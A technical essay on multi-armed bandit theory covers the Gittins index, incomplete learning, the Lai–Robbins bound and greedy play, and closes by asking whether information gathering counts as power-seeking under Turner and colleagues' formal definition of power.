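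The result is surprising because an arm's index doesn't depend on how many other arms there are or how promising they look. Richard Weber's 1992 proof explains why this information is unnecessary, using an imaginary casino that charges a fee for each pull. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) interprets the index as the highest fee a player would pay to play the arm, given present information. At that fee, a player who is free to stop can break even on average but cannot expect a profit.

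Suppose every arm starts with a fee equal to its index. If poor results push an arm's index below its fee, the player would rather leave, so the casino lowers the fee to the new index, which makes playing on just worthwhile. After good results, the casino leaves the fee unchanged. The fee on each arm therefore never rises.

No matter how the player switches between arms, the expected rewards cannot exceed the expected fees, because each fee makes the game fair at best. To break even, the player must not leave an arm while its index is above its fee, since the profits from these good runs make up for the losses on bad ones. A player who follows the index policy never leaves at such a moment, because the arm had the highest index when the player chose it, its index is at least as high now, and the other arms have not changed.

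The player also has no influence over the sequence of fees on a given arm, which depends only on that arm's own results. The player can only choose how to interleave the sequences. For example, if the fees are 0.7 and then 0.5 on one arm, and 0.6 and then 0.4 on the other, paying them from highest to lowest at γ = 0.9 gives the casino a discounted total of about 1.937. Playing the first arm twice and then the second arm twice gives about 1.928. Because an arm's fees never rise and earlier payments count for more, always playing the arm with the highest current fee maximises the casino's discounted income. The index policy does this, and it earns the whole amount back in rewards. Every other policy pays the casino no more and earns at most what it pays, so none has a higher expected reward.

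Scully and Terenin show that the same reasoning applies when information has an explicit fee. In Weitzman's "Pandora's box" problem, an agent can pay to open boxes, then keeps the contents of one open box. Suppose an open box contains 10 and two closed boxes cost 1 each to open. Box 1 contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose box 1, which raises its expected result by 1 after the fee, compared with 0.6 for box 2.

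The index of a closed box is the sure prize g at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the fee. For box 1, ½(14 − g) = 1 gives g = 12. For box 2, ⅕(18 − g) = 1 gives g = 13. The agent should therefore open box 2 first and, if it is empty, open box 1. This order is worth 11.4 on average, and the reverse is worth 11.3. An agent that values information only by its effect on the next choice would mistakenly open box 1 first.

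### Where the theorem stops

According to Chakravorty and Mahajan, the theorem requires that the agent play one arm at a time, that the other arms stay frozen, and that the reward depend only on the arm being played. The agent can therefore set an arm aside and return later to find it unchanged. The arms also need to be independent, because when pulling one arm gives information about another, the index can badly undervalue that pull.

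For instance, suppose exactly one of ten machines always pays 1 and the other nine always pay 0. An eleventh machine always pays 0.01 times the number of the good machine. At γ = 0.99, an agent that pulls the eleventh machine once then knows which one is good, and its expected discounted total is about 99.06. If it instead tries the ten machines one after another, it expects only about 95.62. But the eleventh machine's index is at most 0.10, while each of the others starts with an index of about 0.92. The index policy therefore skips the most useful pull, because a machine's index includes only what the agent can gain by playing that same machine.

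The other condition is geometric discounting. With a constant γ, postponing an arm multiplies all its later rewards by the same factor and leaves its index unchanged. Weber's argument fails when the number of pulls is fixed, because an arm's index then falls even while the agent plays other arms. The index falls because fewer pulls remain in which the agent can use what it might learn from that arm.

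Lattimore gives an exact counterexample with two undiscounted pulls. Each arm's rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 around an unknown mean. The agent's beliefs about these means are also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 for arm 1, and mean ν and variance 1/2 for arm 2. The two-pull indices are about 0.195 for arm 1 and ν + 0.113 for arm 2, so the index policy starts with arm 2 whenever ν is above about 0.082, but the optimal policy does so only if ν is above about 0.116.

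At ν = 0.1, the two policies disagree. Starting with arm 1 gives an expected total of about 0.335, and starting with arm 2 gives about 0.318. The index compares each arm with an imaginary sure payoff, but the agent's real alternative depends on which arm it tries first. After a poor result from arm 1, it can fall back on an arm with an expected payoff of 0.1, whereas after a poor result from arm 2, the fallback has an expected payoff of only 0.

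The loss here is 0.017, and in Lattimore's simulations with two arms and short horizons, the index policy was almost indistinguishable from the optimal one. The failure is a reason to be careful with the theorem, but it does not undermine the claim that reward maximisation produces exploration. The optimal policy in the counterexample also explores, but it assigns a different value to the information.

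### What raises and lowers the bonus

These normal arms also show where the bonus comes from. Let σ² be the variance of the agent's belief about an arm's mean and w the variance of the noise in each reward. One pull will move the agent's estimate up or down by an amount with standard deviation

s = σ²/√(σ² + w).

When two undiscounted pulls remain, solving the break-even equation gives a bonus of about 0.276 × s, so the bonus is proportional to how far the agent expects its estimate to move. With w = 1, this formula reproduces Lattimore's values of 0.195 for σ² = 1 and 0.113 for σ² = 1/2.

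An agent that knows less about an arm expects its payoff estimate to change more after an observation. Gittins and Wang proved in 1992 that, for two standard types of arm, less prior information raises the index when the expected payoff stays the same. For example, *Gittens Index* gives indices of 0.6211, 0.5760 and 0.5554 for Beta(1,1), Beta(2,2) and Beta(3,3) at γ = 0.75, although all three have an expected payoff of 1/2. The bonus, which is the index minus the expected payoff, falls by more than half between Beta(1,1) and Beta(3,3), a difference equivalent to four observations.

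*Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (Yu, 2011) extended the result to a broad family of reward distributions and to many ways of weighting rewards over time. For a fixed expected payoff, the value of the whole bandit problem falls as the agent's prior information about an arm increases. This alone does not determine which arm to pull first, but if two arms have the same expected payoff and the agent discounts geometrically, the less familiar arm has the higher index and is the right choice. Donald Berry conjectured in 1972 that the same holds for arms that pay 1 or 0 when the number of pulls is fixed and rewards are not discounted, and the conjecture was still open when Yu wrote.

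Yu also describes how exploration can end. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between an uncertain arm and a sure payoff, and tries the uncertain arm once. If the result is below the arm's prior expected payoff, the agent should take the sure payoff from then on.

Noise in the rewards has the opposite effect to prior ignorance. In the two-pull problem with σ² = 1, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 lowers the bonus from about 0.195 to 0.123. The next reward is harder to predict, but the agent learns less about the arm from it. Yao proves that, for normal arms with geometric discounting, more noise can never raise the index. An agent with clean observations could add noise to them and then follow any rule available to an agent with noisy ones. Both would expect the same reward, so clean observations are at least as good.

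Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, separates this noise from *volatility*, the speed at which each arm's mean drifts at random. Both leave the agent more uncertain about the current mean, but they have opposite effects on the bonus. More noise never raises the bonus, because it makes each observation less informative about the mean, while more volatility never lowers it, because the drift gives the agent something new to learn.

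Drifting arms fall outside the strict definition of a bandit, and the index theorem does not apply if they drift while the agent plays another arm. Piray still defines the bonus for each arm through the retirement problem, and the comparison also helps explain ordinary bandits. A machine with wildly varying payouts but a known average has no exploration bonus, because no result could change the agent's estimate of that average. A planner of this kind therefore does not value uncertainty for its own sake.

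### Patient agents and upper confidence bounds

Many practical bandit programs use an *upper confidence bound* instead of the index. This bound is an optimistic estimate, equal to the arm's estimated payoff plus a margin for uncertainty, and the program pulls the arm with the highest bound. The margin is an exploration bonus that a designer adds by hand. Russo shows that for arms with normally distributed payoffs and very patient agents, it is nearly equal to the bonus that follows from maximising reward.

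Suppose the agent's belief about an arm's mean is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As γ approaches 1, the index approaches

μ + Φ⁻¹(γ) × σ,

where Φ⁻¹(γ) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability γ. At γ = 0.99, this point is about 2.33. The formula then gives the payoff that the agent thinks the arm has only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding.

Russo explains that a patient agent can test an arm for a long time because, if the arm has a reasonable chance of proving better than the sure alternative, the later gains will far outweigh the reward lost during testing. The alternative is therefore worth choosing only if the arm is very unlikely to beat it. To prove this, Russo combines an upper bound, which assumes the arm reveals its quality at once, with a lower bound from a crude plan in which the agent tests the arm for a set number of pulls and then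 either keeps it forever or retires. The two bounds converge as the agent becomes more patient.

The match can be loose at ordinary levels of patience. For the untried Beta(1,1) arm, which is not one of Russo's normal arms, the agent's 99th percentile for the payoff is 0.99, while the index at γ = 0.99 is about 0.87. Russo also warns that upper confidence bounds can lead to wasteful exploration when rewards are very noisy relative to the time available, which the index takes into account. Lattimore notes a similar difference near the end of a fixed number of pulls, where the finite-horizon index shrinks towards the estimated payoff but the standard upper confidence bound keeps growing. An agent that follows the standard bound may thus still be exploring when it has no time left to use what it learns.

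### The most informative arm is not always the best choice

The optimal agent pulls the arm with the highest index, and the bonus is only one part of an index. Suppose one arm has the belief Beta(3,2) and another is an untried Beta(1,1) arm. One pull would move the untried arm's expected payoff from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, and the familiar arm's from 0.60 to about 0.67 or 0.50. The untried arm offers more information, and at γ = 0.75 it has the larger bonus, 0.121 against 0.061. But the familiar arm has the higher index, 0.6607 against 0.6211, so the agent should pull it.

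A different final goal can reverse this choice. Suppose each success yields a red token and each failure a blue one, and a second agent wants blue tokens as much as the first wants red. For the second agent, the familiar arm is Beta(2,3), with an expected payoff of 0.40 and an index of 0.4641. The untried arm is still Beta(1,1), with an index of 0.6211, so the second agent should pull it. Both agents have a positive exploration bonus for each arm and the same bonus for the untried arm, but only the second agent should try that arm now.

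## The view that exploration depends on patience, priors and the structure of the arms

A positive exploration bonus does not guarantee that an agent will find out which arm is best. Economists and statisticians have proved that, after some bad luck, even an optimal agent can abandon an arm permanently while its exploration bonus is still positive. Their results support a more conditional view of information gathering, in which an agent explores for a time if it is patient enough, if its prior allows for results that would change its choice, and if it cannot get the same information without exploring.

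### Abandoning the better arm

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated the prices a shop might charge as the arms of a bandit. The shop can find out how many customers will buy at a given price only by charging it. Rothschild showed that a shop following an optimal policy may never learn the truth about demand. In *incomplete learning*, an agent rationally stops testing the better arm and settles permanently on an inferior one. Two shops with the same customers and the same initial beliefs could therefore charge different prices indefinitely.

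Suppose an agent has three pulls and two arms. One arm always pays 0.58. The other has a true success rate of 0.9, but the agent starts with a Beta(1,1) prior and so expects 0.5. With this prior, the agent would be indifferent between the arms on the first pull if the sure arm paid 13/22, or about 0.591. Because the sure arm pays less than that, the agent tries the uncertain arm first. It expects a total of 1.76 this way, compared with 1.74 from pulling the sure arm three times.

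With probability 0.1, the pull fails. The agent then retires, as in the earlier three-pull calculation, and collects 1.16 from two pulls of the sure arm. The arm it abandoned would have yielded an average total of 1.8 over those two pulls.

This result does not require a deadline. Suppose the agent plays forever with γ = 0.9 and the sure arm yields 0.6. The untried arm has an index of about 0.703, so the agent tries it. After one failure, the arm's expected payoff is 1/3, so a second try would give up about 0.267 relative to the sure arm. Even if that pull revealed the arm's true success rate, as in Russo's upper bound, the expected gain on each later pull would be only (1 − 0.6)³/3, or about 0.021. Discounted, these gains total 9 × 0.021, or about 0.19. This is less than the 0.267 given up, so the agent returns to the sure arm permanently.

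The same reasoning covers longer runs of bad luck. If the uncertain arm fails on its first n pulls and the sure arm pays λ, the agent will certainly have left once

1/(n + 2) + [γ/(1 − γ)] × (1 − λ)^(n+2)/(n + 2) < λ.

The left side shrinks towards zero as n grows for any γ below 1, so some finite run of failures is always enough to make the agent abandon the arm. Every arm that sometimes fails has a positive probability of starting with such a run, so patience makes abandoning a better arm rarer but doesn't rule it out. With a sure payoff of 0.6, one failure is enough at γ = 0.9, three at γ = 0.99 and five at γ = 0.999. An arm with a success rate of 0.9 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting with five failures.

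The prior matters too. If an agent is certain that the uncertain arm's success rate lies between 0 and 0.6, it will never try that arm, however patient it is, because it would not believe the arm beats a sure 0.6 after any result.

The agent can also stop learning when every arm is uncertain. Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, studied independent arms with geometric discounting, where each arm belongs to one of a finite number of types. They proved that whichever arm an optimal agent picks has a positive probability of remaining the optimal choice for ever. In job search, one of their applications, a worker might stay in a first job for life and never discover that another employer would have been better. They also showed that a better arm is more likely to be kept for ever if higher rewards are always stronger evidence of a better type, but not necessarily otherwise.

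Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced incomplete learning to the discounting of future rewards in a general class of bandits for which the Gittins index gives the optimal strategy. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, examined a wider range of control problems. They found that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in only some of these problems.

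### As the discount factor approaches 1

All these agents discount the future, but their preference for early rewards disappears as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Kelly (1981), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, showed that in this limit the optimal policy approaches the *rule of least failures*, under which the agent pulls the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties by choosing the arm with the most successes. The result holds for independent arms that pay 1 or 0 and share a common prior, subject to a mild regularity condition.

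Under the rule, the agent should pull an arm with no successes and one failure over an arm with nine successes and two failures. Although this can look perverse, the arm with one failure might still turn out to be excellent, and an agent with a practically unlimited future loses almost nothing by testing it.

An agent that followed this rule for ever would keep returning to every arm that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because every other such arm would eventually fail often enough to send it back. These returns would permanently lower its average payoff. An arm with a success rate of 0.9 takes ten pulls on average to produce a failure, and one with a rate of 0.5 takes two. Because the rule keeps the number of failures on each arm roughly equal, the worse arm gets about one pull in six, and the average payoff stays near 0.83 instead of rising to 0.9.

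For any fixed discount factor below 1, an optimal agent eventually stops exploring. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) relays Kelly's own account of the discounted problem, which has three stages. The agent starts with a version of the least-failures rule, which Kelly called "information gathering", then moves further and further away from that rule, and finally always pulls the same arm. Greater patience brings early play closer to the least-failures rule.

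### When the agent has nothing to gain by exploring

In some bandits, even a very patient agent should be greedy, because pulling the arm that looks best provides all the information worth having. The simplest case is in *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2022). One arm has an unknown average payoff and another always pays 1. In every round, the agent sees what the first arm would have paid, whichever arm it pulls. Both arms therefore reduce its uncertainty equally, and it should choose the first whenever its estimate of that arm's average payoff is above 1. Cohen and Treetanthiploet use the example to argue that an agent has reason to want a *reduction* in uncertainty, rather than to prefer uncertain options, as upper confidence bounds are commonly read to imply.

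Sometimes the arms are linked, so that pulling one also gives information about the other. Jacko reports a 1956 result by Bradt and colleagues that the greedy policy is optimal under any prior if the success rates of two arms add up to 1. If the rates are p and 1 − p, a success on the first arm and a failure on the second both have probability p, so they are the same evidence about p. Both arms are therefore equally informative, and the agent loses no information by choosing the one with the higher expected payoff.

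Greedy play can also be optimal when the arms are independent and the agent learns only about the arm it pulls. Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies*, assumed that every arm has one of the same two reward distributions. For instance, each arm might succeed either 80 per cent or 30 per cent of the time. They proved that an arm's Gittins index rises strictly with the probability that it is the better type. Its expected payoff does too, so both measures rank the arms in the same order. An arm with a 60 per cent chance of being the better type ranks above one with a 50 per cent chance, even though the agent is more uncertain about the second. The arms still have exploration bonuses, but these never change which arm ranks first, so greedy play is uniquely optimal whatever the discount factor.

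### Where greedy learning succeeds and where it fails

A designer may only want to know whether a greedy agent will eventually stop making mistakes, which is a lower standard than optimality. The usual measure is *regret*, the expected shortfall in total reward compared with always pulling the best arm. Regret is *linear* if it grows in proportion to the number of pulls, as it does when the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per pull, and *sublinear* if the average loss per pull falls towards zero.

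In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out, for any finite list of possible reward functions, exactly when a greedy agent achieves sublinear regret. A reward function assigns an average payoff to every arm. The agent knows the list but not which function on it is true. It starts with some observations collected in advance. Each round, it finds the function that best fits its data so far and pulls the arm that would be best under that function.

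The condition for success is *self-identifiability*. A suboptimal arm is self-identifiable if knowing only the list and the arm's exact average payoff would be enough to prove that the arm is suboptimal. The problem is self-identifiable if every suboptimal arm is.

Two arms whose average rewards sum to a known value meet the condition. Suppose the averages are 0.5 and 0.6 and the agent knows that they sum to 1.1. If it keeps pulling the worse arm, its estimate for that arm approaches 0.5, so it infers that the other arm averages 0.6 and switches. Without the known sum, an average of 0.5 is compatible with the other arm averaging 0.4. Slivkins and colleagues call such a false alternative a *decoy*, meaning a reward function whose best arm is actually suboptimal but has exactly the average reward the function predicts. An agent that believes the decoy keeps pulling that arm and never discovers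 its mistake, because the rewards match its predictions.

They proved that a problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. When there is no decoy, a greedy agent's regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy, a greedy agent that starts with one observation of each arm has a positive probability of pulling the decoy's arm forever, which makes its regret linear.

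With the success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and no known sum, this can happen after one pull of each arm. Suppose the agent then always chooses the arm with the higher observed average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm shows a failure and the worse arm a success. The better arm's average then stays at 0 and the worse arm's stays above 0, so the agent never switches. Over the next 10,000 pulls, it gets 1,000 fewer successes on average than the better arm would give, so this case adds 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 to its expected regret.

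Structure helps less often than one might hope. In a *linear* bandit, each arm's average payoff is a weighted sum of its known features, so pulling one arm gives information about others. Suppose each arm has two settings, each +1 or −1, and the true weights are 0.5 and 0.25. The arm (+1, +1) is best and pays 0.75, while (+1, −1) pays 0.25. If the weights were instead 0.125 and −0.125, (+1, −1) would still pay 0.25 but would be the best arm. An agent that believes in those weights will keep pulling (+1, −1). Slivkins and colleagues found decoys like this for almost all linear problems and for almost all *Lipschitz* problems, in which similar arms have similar payoffs.

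A greedy agent does better when it receives new information about its situation before each choice, as a website does when a new visitor arrives. If payoffs are linear and these contexts vary enough, the variation leads the agent to gather the data it needs. Slivkins and colleagues nonetheless argue that greedy play succeeds only because self-identifiable problems are easy. Any algorithm achieves sublinear regret on these problems under the mild condition that it stops pulling an arm once it is confident of the arm's average payoff and that the arm is suboptimal.

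A group of agents can permanently fail to learn which arm is better even if every agent is patient enough to explore. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies agents who act in sequence, such as shoppers who read reviews before buying several times. Each agent sees the full record of everyone before it, then makes a fixed number of consecutive pulls. It has reason to explore on its early pulls for the sake of its later ones, but it does not care about its successors. The model has two uncertain arms with Beta priors, a small cost per pull and the option of skipping a round. For any fixed episode length, there is a positive probability that the agents stop trying the better arm after a limited number of pulls, and regret averaged over the prior is linear.

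The agents' goals can also matter. If two arms have fixed payoffs and each agent pulls twice but cares only about the better result, the first agent loses nothing by trying both arms, and every later agent then knows which arm is better.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

The main reply to all this is that some good policies can never stop exploring. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered policies that perform well on *every* instance of a bandit problem. Their condition is that, whatever the true payoffs, regret after n pulls must grow more slowly than any positive power of n, even one as small as n^0.01. They proved that such a policy must pull each worse arm an expected number of times that is, for large n, at least about

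(log n) / I(p, q),

where p is the success rate of the worse arm, q is that of the best arm, and log is the natural logarithm. For arms that pay 1 or 0,

I(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler number*, measures how much evidence one pull provides, on average, that the arm's success rate is p rather than q.

For success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. The constant in front of log n is therefore 1/0.0204, or about 49. Since log 10,000 is about 9.21, the policy must give the worse arm roughly 450 of its first 10,000 pulls. The theorem concerns the limit of large n, so 450 is a guide and not an exact minimum. Each of those pulls loses 0.1 on average, for a regret of about 45. If the better arm had a success rate of 0.9, the constant would be about 2 and the worse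 arm would need only about 18 pulls.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the real one, the arms have rates of 0.5 and 0.6. In the other, the first arm's rate is just above 0.6 and the second is unchanged. A policy that performs well in every world must give the first arm nearly all its pulls in the other world, so its chance of pulling that arm only a few hundred times there must be tiny, close to 1/n. But the worlds differ only in the first arm's results. After T pulls of that arm, the record is typically about e^(T × 0.0204) times as probable in the real world as in the other. If T is much smaller than (log n)/0.0204, this factor is much smaller than n, so an outcome with a tiny chance in the other world still has a small chance in the real one. The policy must therefore pull the first arm at least about (log n)/0.0204 times in the real world.

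This argument also explains why knowing the sum of the rates matters. If the agent knows that the rates sum to 1.1, the first arm cannot have a rate above 0.6 while the second stays at 0.6, which rules out the case that made continued checking necessary.

### Why both results hold

Lai and Robbins proved that good policies must keep testing worse arms, whereas Brezzi and Lai proved that optimal discounted agents may stop. These results are compatible because the agents have different objectives. The discounted agent maximises its average reward over the worlds its prior allows, giving later rewards less weight. It can accept a small chance of a permanent mistake because the resulting loss is limited. At γ = 0.9, losing 0.3 on every pull for ever is equivalent to losing only 3 units of present reward.

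A policy of the Lai–Robbins kind has to do well in each world separately, over an unlimited number of undiscounted pulls, so the regret from a permanent mistake grows without limit. The agent with the sure 0.6 and the uncertain arm whose true success rate is 0.9 permanently leaves the better arm after an initial failure, which has probability 0.1. It then loses an average of 0.3 per pull, so its expected undiscounted regret grows by at least about 0.03 per pull. This linear growth violates the condition in the theorem.

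Jacko describes the difference as one between schools of research. The school of Robbins puts complete learning first and considers the reward lost to it second. The schools of Gittins and Donald Berry both weigh learning against earning, but Gittins's uses a discount factor to set the balance and Berry's uses a fixed number of pulls. An agent can move from Gittins's approach to Robbins's by becoming more patient as it plays. Some policies that use optimistic approximations to the Gittins index, with a discount factor that rises over time, meet the Lai–Robbins bound exactly.

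The Lai–Robbins bound gives only limited support to the claim that information gathering is a convergent goal. It shows that a policy must keep exploring if it is required to perform well in every possible world. A designer might set that standard, and it is sensible if no prior can be trusted. But it does not follow from wanting a particular outcome, and an agent that only wants to maximise discounted reward has no reason to adopt it and may eventually stop exploring.

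### How the bonus fades

Even a policy that meets the bound explores less and less often. If two arms have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the worse arm needs one more pull each time the total number of pulls grows by about 2 per cent. The gap between pulls of the worse arm is therefore about 200 pulls after the first 10,000 and more than 20,000 after the first million.

For an agent that follows the Gittins index, the bonus of any arm it keeps pulling shrinks towards zero. A pull can at best reveal the arm's true average payoff, and the value of knowing it depends on how far it might be from the agent's estimate. The bonus is therefore at most γ/(1 − γ) times half the standard deviation of the agent's belief about that average, and that standard deviation shrinks towards zero as results accumulate.

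For the normal arms from the two-pull problem, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the bonus falls quickly, from about 0.195 for an untried arm to 0.026 after nine observations and 0.003 after 99. By then the index is practically the same as the expected payoff. Cohen and Treetanthiploet give a matching limit on what the agent could lose by ceasing to explore. If it chose the arm that looks best now and never switched, its expected loss would be at most proportional to the standard deviation of its beliefs.

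When the agent abandons an arm, however, that arm's bonus stays the same. After one failure, the Beta(1,2) arm has an expected payoff of 0.33 and, at γ = 0.9, an index of about 0.50, so its bonus is about 0.17. The sure arm yields 0.6, which is above that index, so the agent pulls the sure arm from then on, even though it has nothing left to learn from it. An agent that wanted to reduce its uncertainty for its own sake would pull the uncertain arm instead.

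A tendency that ends in this way could still be a drive, since hunger also ends when a person has eaten. But hunger comes back whether or not the person has learned anything new about food, while an optimal bandit player starts exploring again only if something changes the calculation, such as a new arm, a payoff that drifts or a fall in the sure payoff. One could still say that the agent has a drive in Omohundro's sense of a tendency that is present unless something counteracts it, because it is always disposed to gather information when the expected benefit outweighs the payoff it gives up. That disposition lasts as long as the agent does, but in an unchanging bandit it may produce a single exploratory pull, or none.

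## The view that gaining information in a bandit is not gaining power

Pulling an arm in a bandit does not change the machines, and under the best-known formal definition of power, an agent that has just learned which arm is best has no more power than before. Writers on AI risk, however, often treat information as a kind of power, as they do resources, self-preservation and better cognition. Bostrom lists all of these as convergent instrumental goals, with information included under better cognition.

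### Power as average optimal value

The definition comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, let V*(s, R) be the most discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can expect from state s onwards. Each reward function represents one goal, so Turner and colleagues average over many of them:

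POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, and this average stays finite as γ approaches 1. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

In an example from Turner's essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), an agent can take some candy or wait, and after waiting it can have chocolate or hug a friend. Candy, chocolate and the hug each last forever. Suppose every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). An agent that has taken the candy has one possible future, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that has waited can still choose between two,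 so its POWER is 2/3. Waiting is therefore a way to seek power. If the agent cares enough about the future, waiting is also optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the agent can reach two of the three final states only by waiting.

A bandit has no forks of this kind. Rewards in this framework belong to states, so let the state record the result of the last pull, such as the colour of a token. The next result depends on which arm the agent pulls and not on the last result. The quantity inside the average is then

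V*(s, R) − R(s) = γ × (the highest expected V* of the next state, over all arms).

The right-hand side is the same for every s, so POWER is the same in every state and no pull can change it. If five machines each dispense a different prize every time, POWER is 5/6 after every pull. Turner and colleagues prove that 5/6 is the maximum for any state in a five-state problem, and that a state reaches it if the agent can move from there to any state in one step and can stay wherever it goes. By this measure, the player already has as much power as possible before it learns anything.

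The result follows from the use of *optimal* value. For each goal, the calculation assumes that the agent plays as well as the true odds allow, so an agent that wants the blue prize goes straight to the blue machine. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the agent doesn't know which machine is blue, so finding out doesn't increase the calculated value.

### Retargetability and the five-armed bandit

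Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), dropped the assumption of optimal play. One of their examples is a bandit learner that explores at random. This example is not evidence that exploring is a way of seeking power, although the paper's title could suggest that it is.

Suppose a decision-maker chooses from two sets of options, A and B, and its choice depends on a reward function. All the reward functions we can produce by reassigning the same rewards to different options form an *orbit*. The decision-maker is *n-retargetable* from A to B if each reward function that makes it favour A has n rearrangements that make it favour B. The rearrangements must be reward functions that the decision-maker could receive, and they must all be distinct, even when they come from different reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least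 n times as many reward functions in each orbit then make it favour B as make it favour A. This follows by counting, since each reward function that makes it favour A has its own n rearrangements that make it favour B.

Their bandit comes from the opening of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. These five actions are the arms, each with a fixed reward. Set A contains only "down" and set B contains the other four. The learner has 100 trials. On most of them it pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward, but with probability ε it pulls a different arm at random. Because the rewards are fixed, it replaces its estimate for an arm with the reward that arm just gave. After the last trial, it settles on the arm with the highest estimate.

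Turner and Tadepalli show that the learner settles on the best arm with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰.

On each trial, the learner pulls the best arm with probability at least ε/4, and one pull is enough to reveal its reward. At ε = 0.1, the learner settles on the best arm with probability at least 0.92.

If the five rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, there are 120 ways to assign them to the arms. "Down" gets the 5 in 24 of these, and one of the other arms gets it in the other 96. The learner therefore favours set B in four times as many cases as it favours "down". In the terms of the theorem, whenever "down" has the highest reward, swapping that reward with each of the other four gives four cases that favour B.

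This ratio describes where the learner ends up, not how much it explores. The designer fixed ε in advance, so the learner makes about ten exploratory pulls regardless of how the rewards are arranged. The same tendency appears in agents that learn nothing. An agent that knows every reward and picks the best arm chooses from B in 96 of the 120 cases, and so does an agent that picks the worst arm. An agent that picks at random has a 4/5 chance of choosing from B in each of the 120 cases. "Down" is not special either, since the learner tends to avoid "jump" in exactly the same sense.

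The larger set of actions can even lead to less power. Turner and Tadepalli consider a case in which the player dies unless it goes down. A decision-maker that assigns rewards directly to actions would still choose one of the other four actions under most assignments, and die. One that assigns rewards to later outcomes, such as which room it ends up in, would usually go down, because most of those outcomes require it to survive. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability over actions, which is what their bandit result shows, as less concerning and less useful in practice than retargetability over final outcomes.

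### Putting beliefs into the state

The case for counting information as power starts from a different definition of the state. In the Bayes-adaptive problem, the agent's state includes what it has learned, so pulling an arm moves it to a new state. One can then ask whether better-informed states let the agent achieve more.

Lidayan and colleagues provide a way to measure this. Let V(s, h) be the value of being in physical state s with history h, for an agent that learns and acts optimally from there on, and let h₀ be the history at the start. They split this value into two parts:

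- The *value of opportunity* is V(s, h₀), which is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing.
- The *value of information* is V(s, h) − V(s, h₀), which is the difference made by what the agent has learned.

The caterpillar in their earlier example changes the value of opportunity when it crawls from the weed to the bush, and the value of information when it finds out whether the bush has food. If nothing the agent has learned can help it get more reward, its value of information is zero.

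In a bandit with no deadline, there is only one physical state, so the value of opportunity never changes and every change in value comes from information. (If the number of pulls is fixed, the number remaining acts as a physical state, and the value of opportunity falls as the agent uses them up.)

In the earlier example, the sure arm pays 0.6 and the unknown arm is equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time. At γ = 0.9, pulling the sure arm forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If the agent tries the unknown arm first, it either gets 1 on every pull, worth 10, or gets 0 once and then returns to the sure arm, worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The average is 7.7, so the agent should try the unknown arm. The value of opportunity is 7.7 throughout. After a payoff of 1, the agent's position is worth 10 and its value of information is 2.3. After a payoff of 0, its position is worth 6 and its value of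 information is −1.7. Bad news can therefore leave an agent worse off than it thought it was, although the value of information still averages 0.3 across the two results.

### Why expected value does not fall with learning

The average is never a loss, whatever the arms are like. The proof uses the same idea as Good's theorem and has three steps.

1. Fix a policy π for all later pulls. If the true payoffs of the arms are θ, this policy has some expected total reward G(π, θ). An agent with belief b therefore expects Σ b(θ) G(π, θ), summed over the possible payoffs. As a function of b, this is a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two possibilities.
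2. The value V(b) is the highest of these lines at each b. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend upwards but not downwards, so V is *convex*. This means that its value at an average of several beliefs is no higher than the average of its values at those beliefs.
3. Before a pull, the agent doesn't know which belief it will hold afterwards, but the possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to its present belief b. The expected value after the pull is therefore at least V(b).

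In the example, let p be the probability that the unknown arm pays 1. Then V(p) is the larger of 6 and 5.4 + 4.6p, which is flat up to about p = 0.13 and then rises. Pulling the unknown arm moves the agent from p = 1/2, where V is 7.7, to either p = 0 or p = 1, where V averages 8.

Unlike Good's theorem, this result also covers pulls that reduce the agent's immediate reward, because that loss doesn't affect the value of the agent's later position. The proof holds for any single reward function, so it also holds for an average over many. If we define power as the average value of a belief state across reward functions, no pull reduces power in expectation, and a pull that teaches the agent something useful increases it in expectation.

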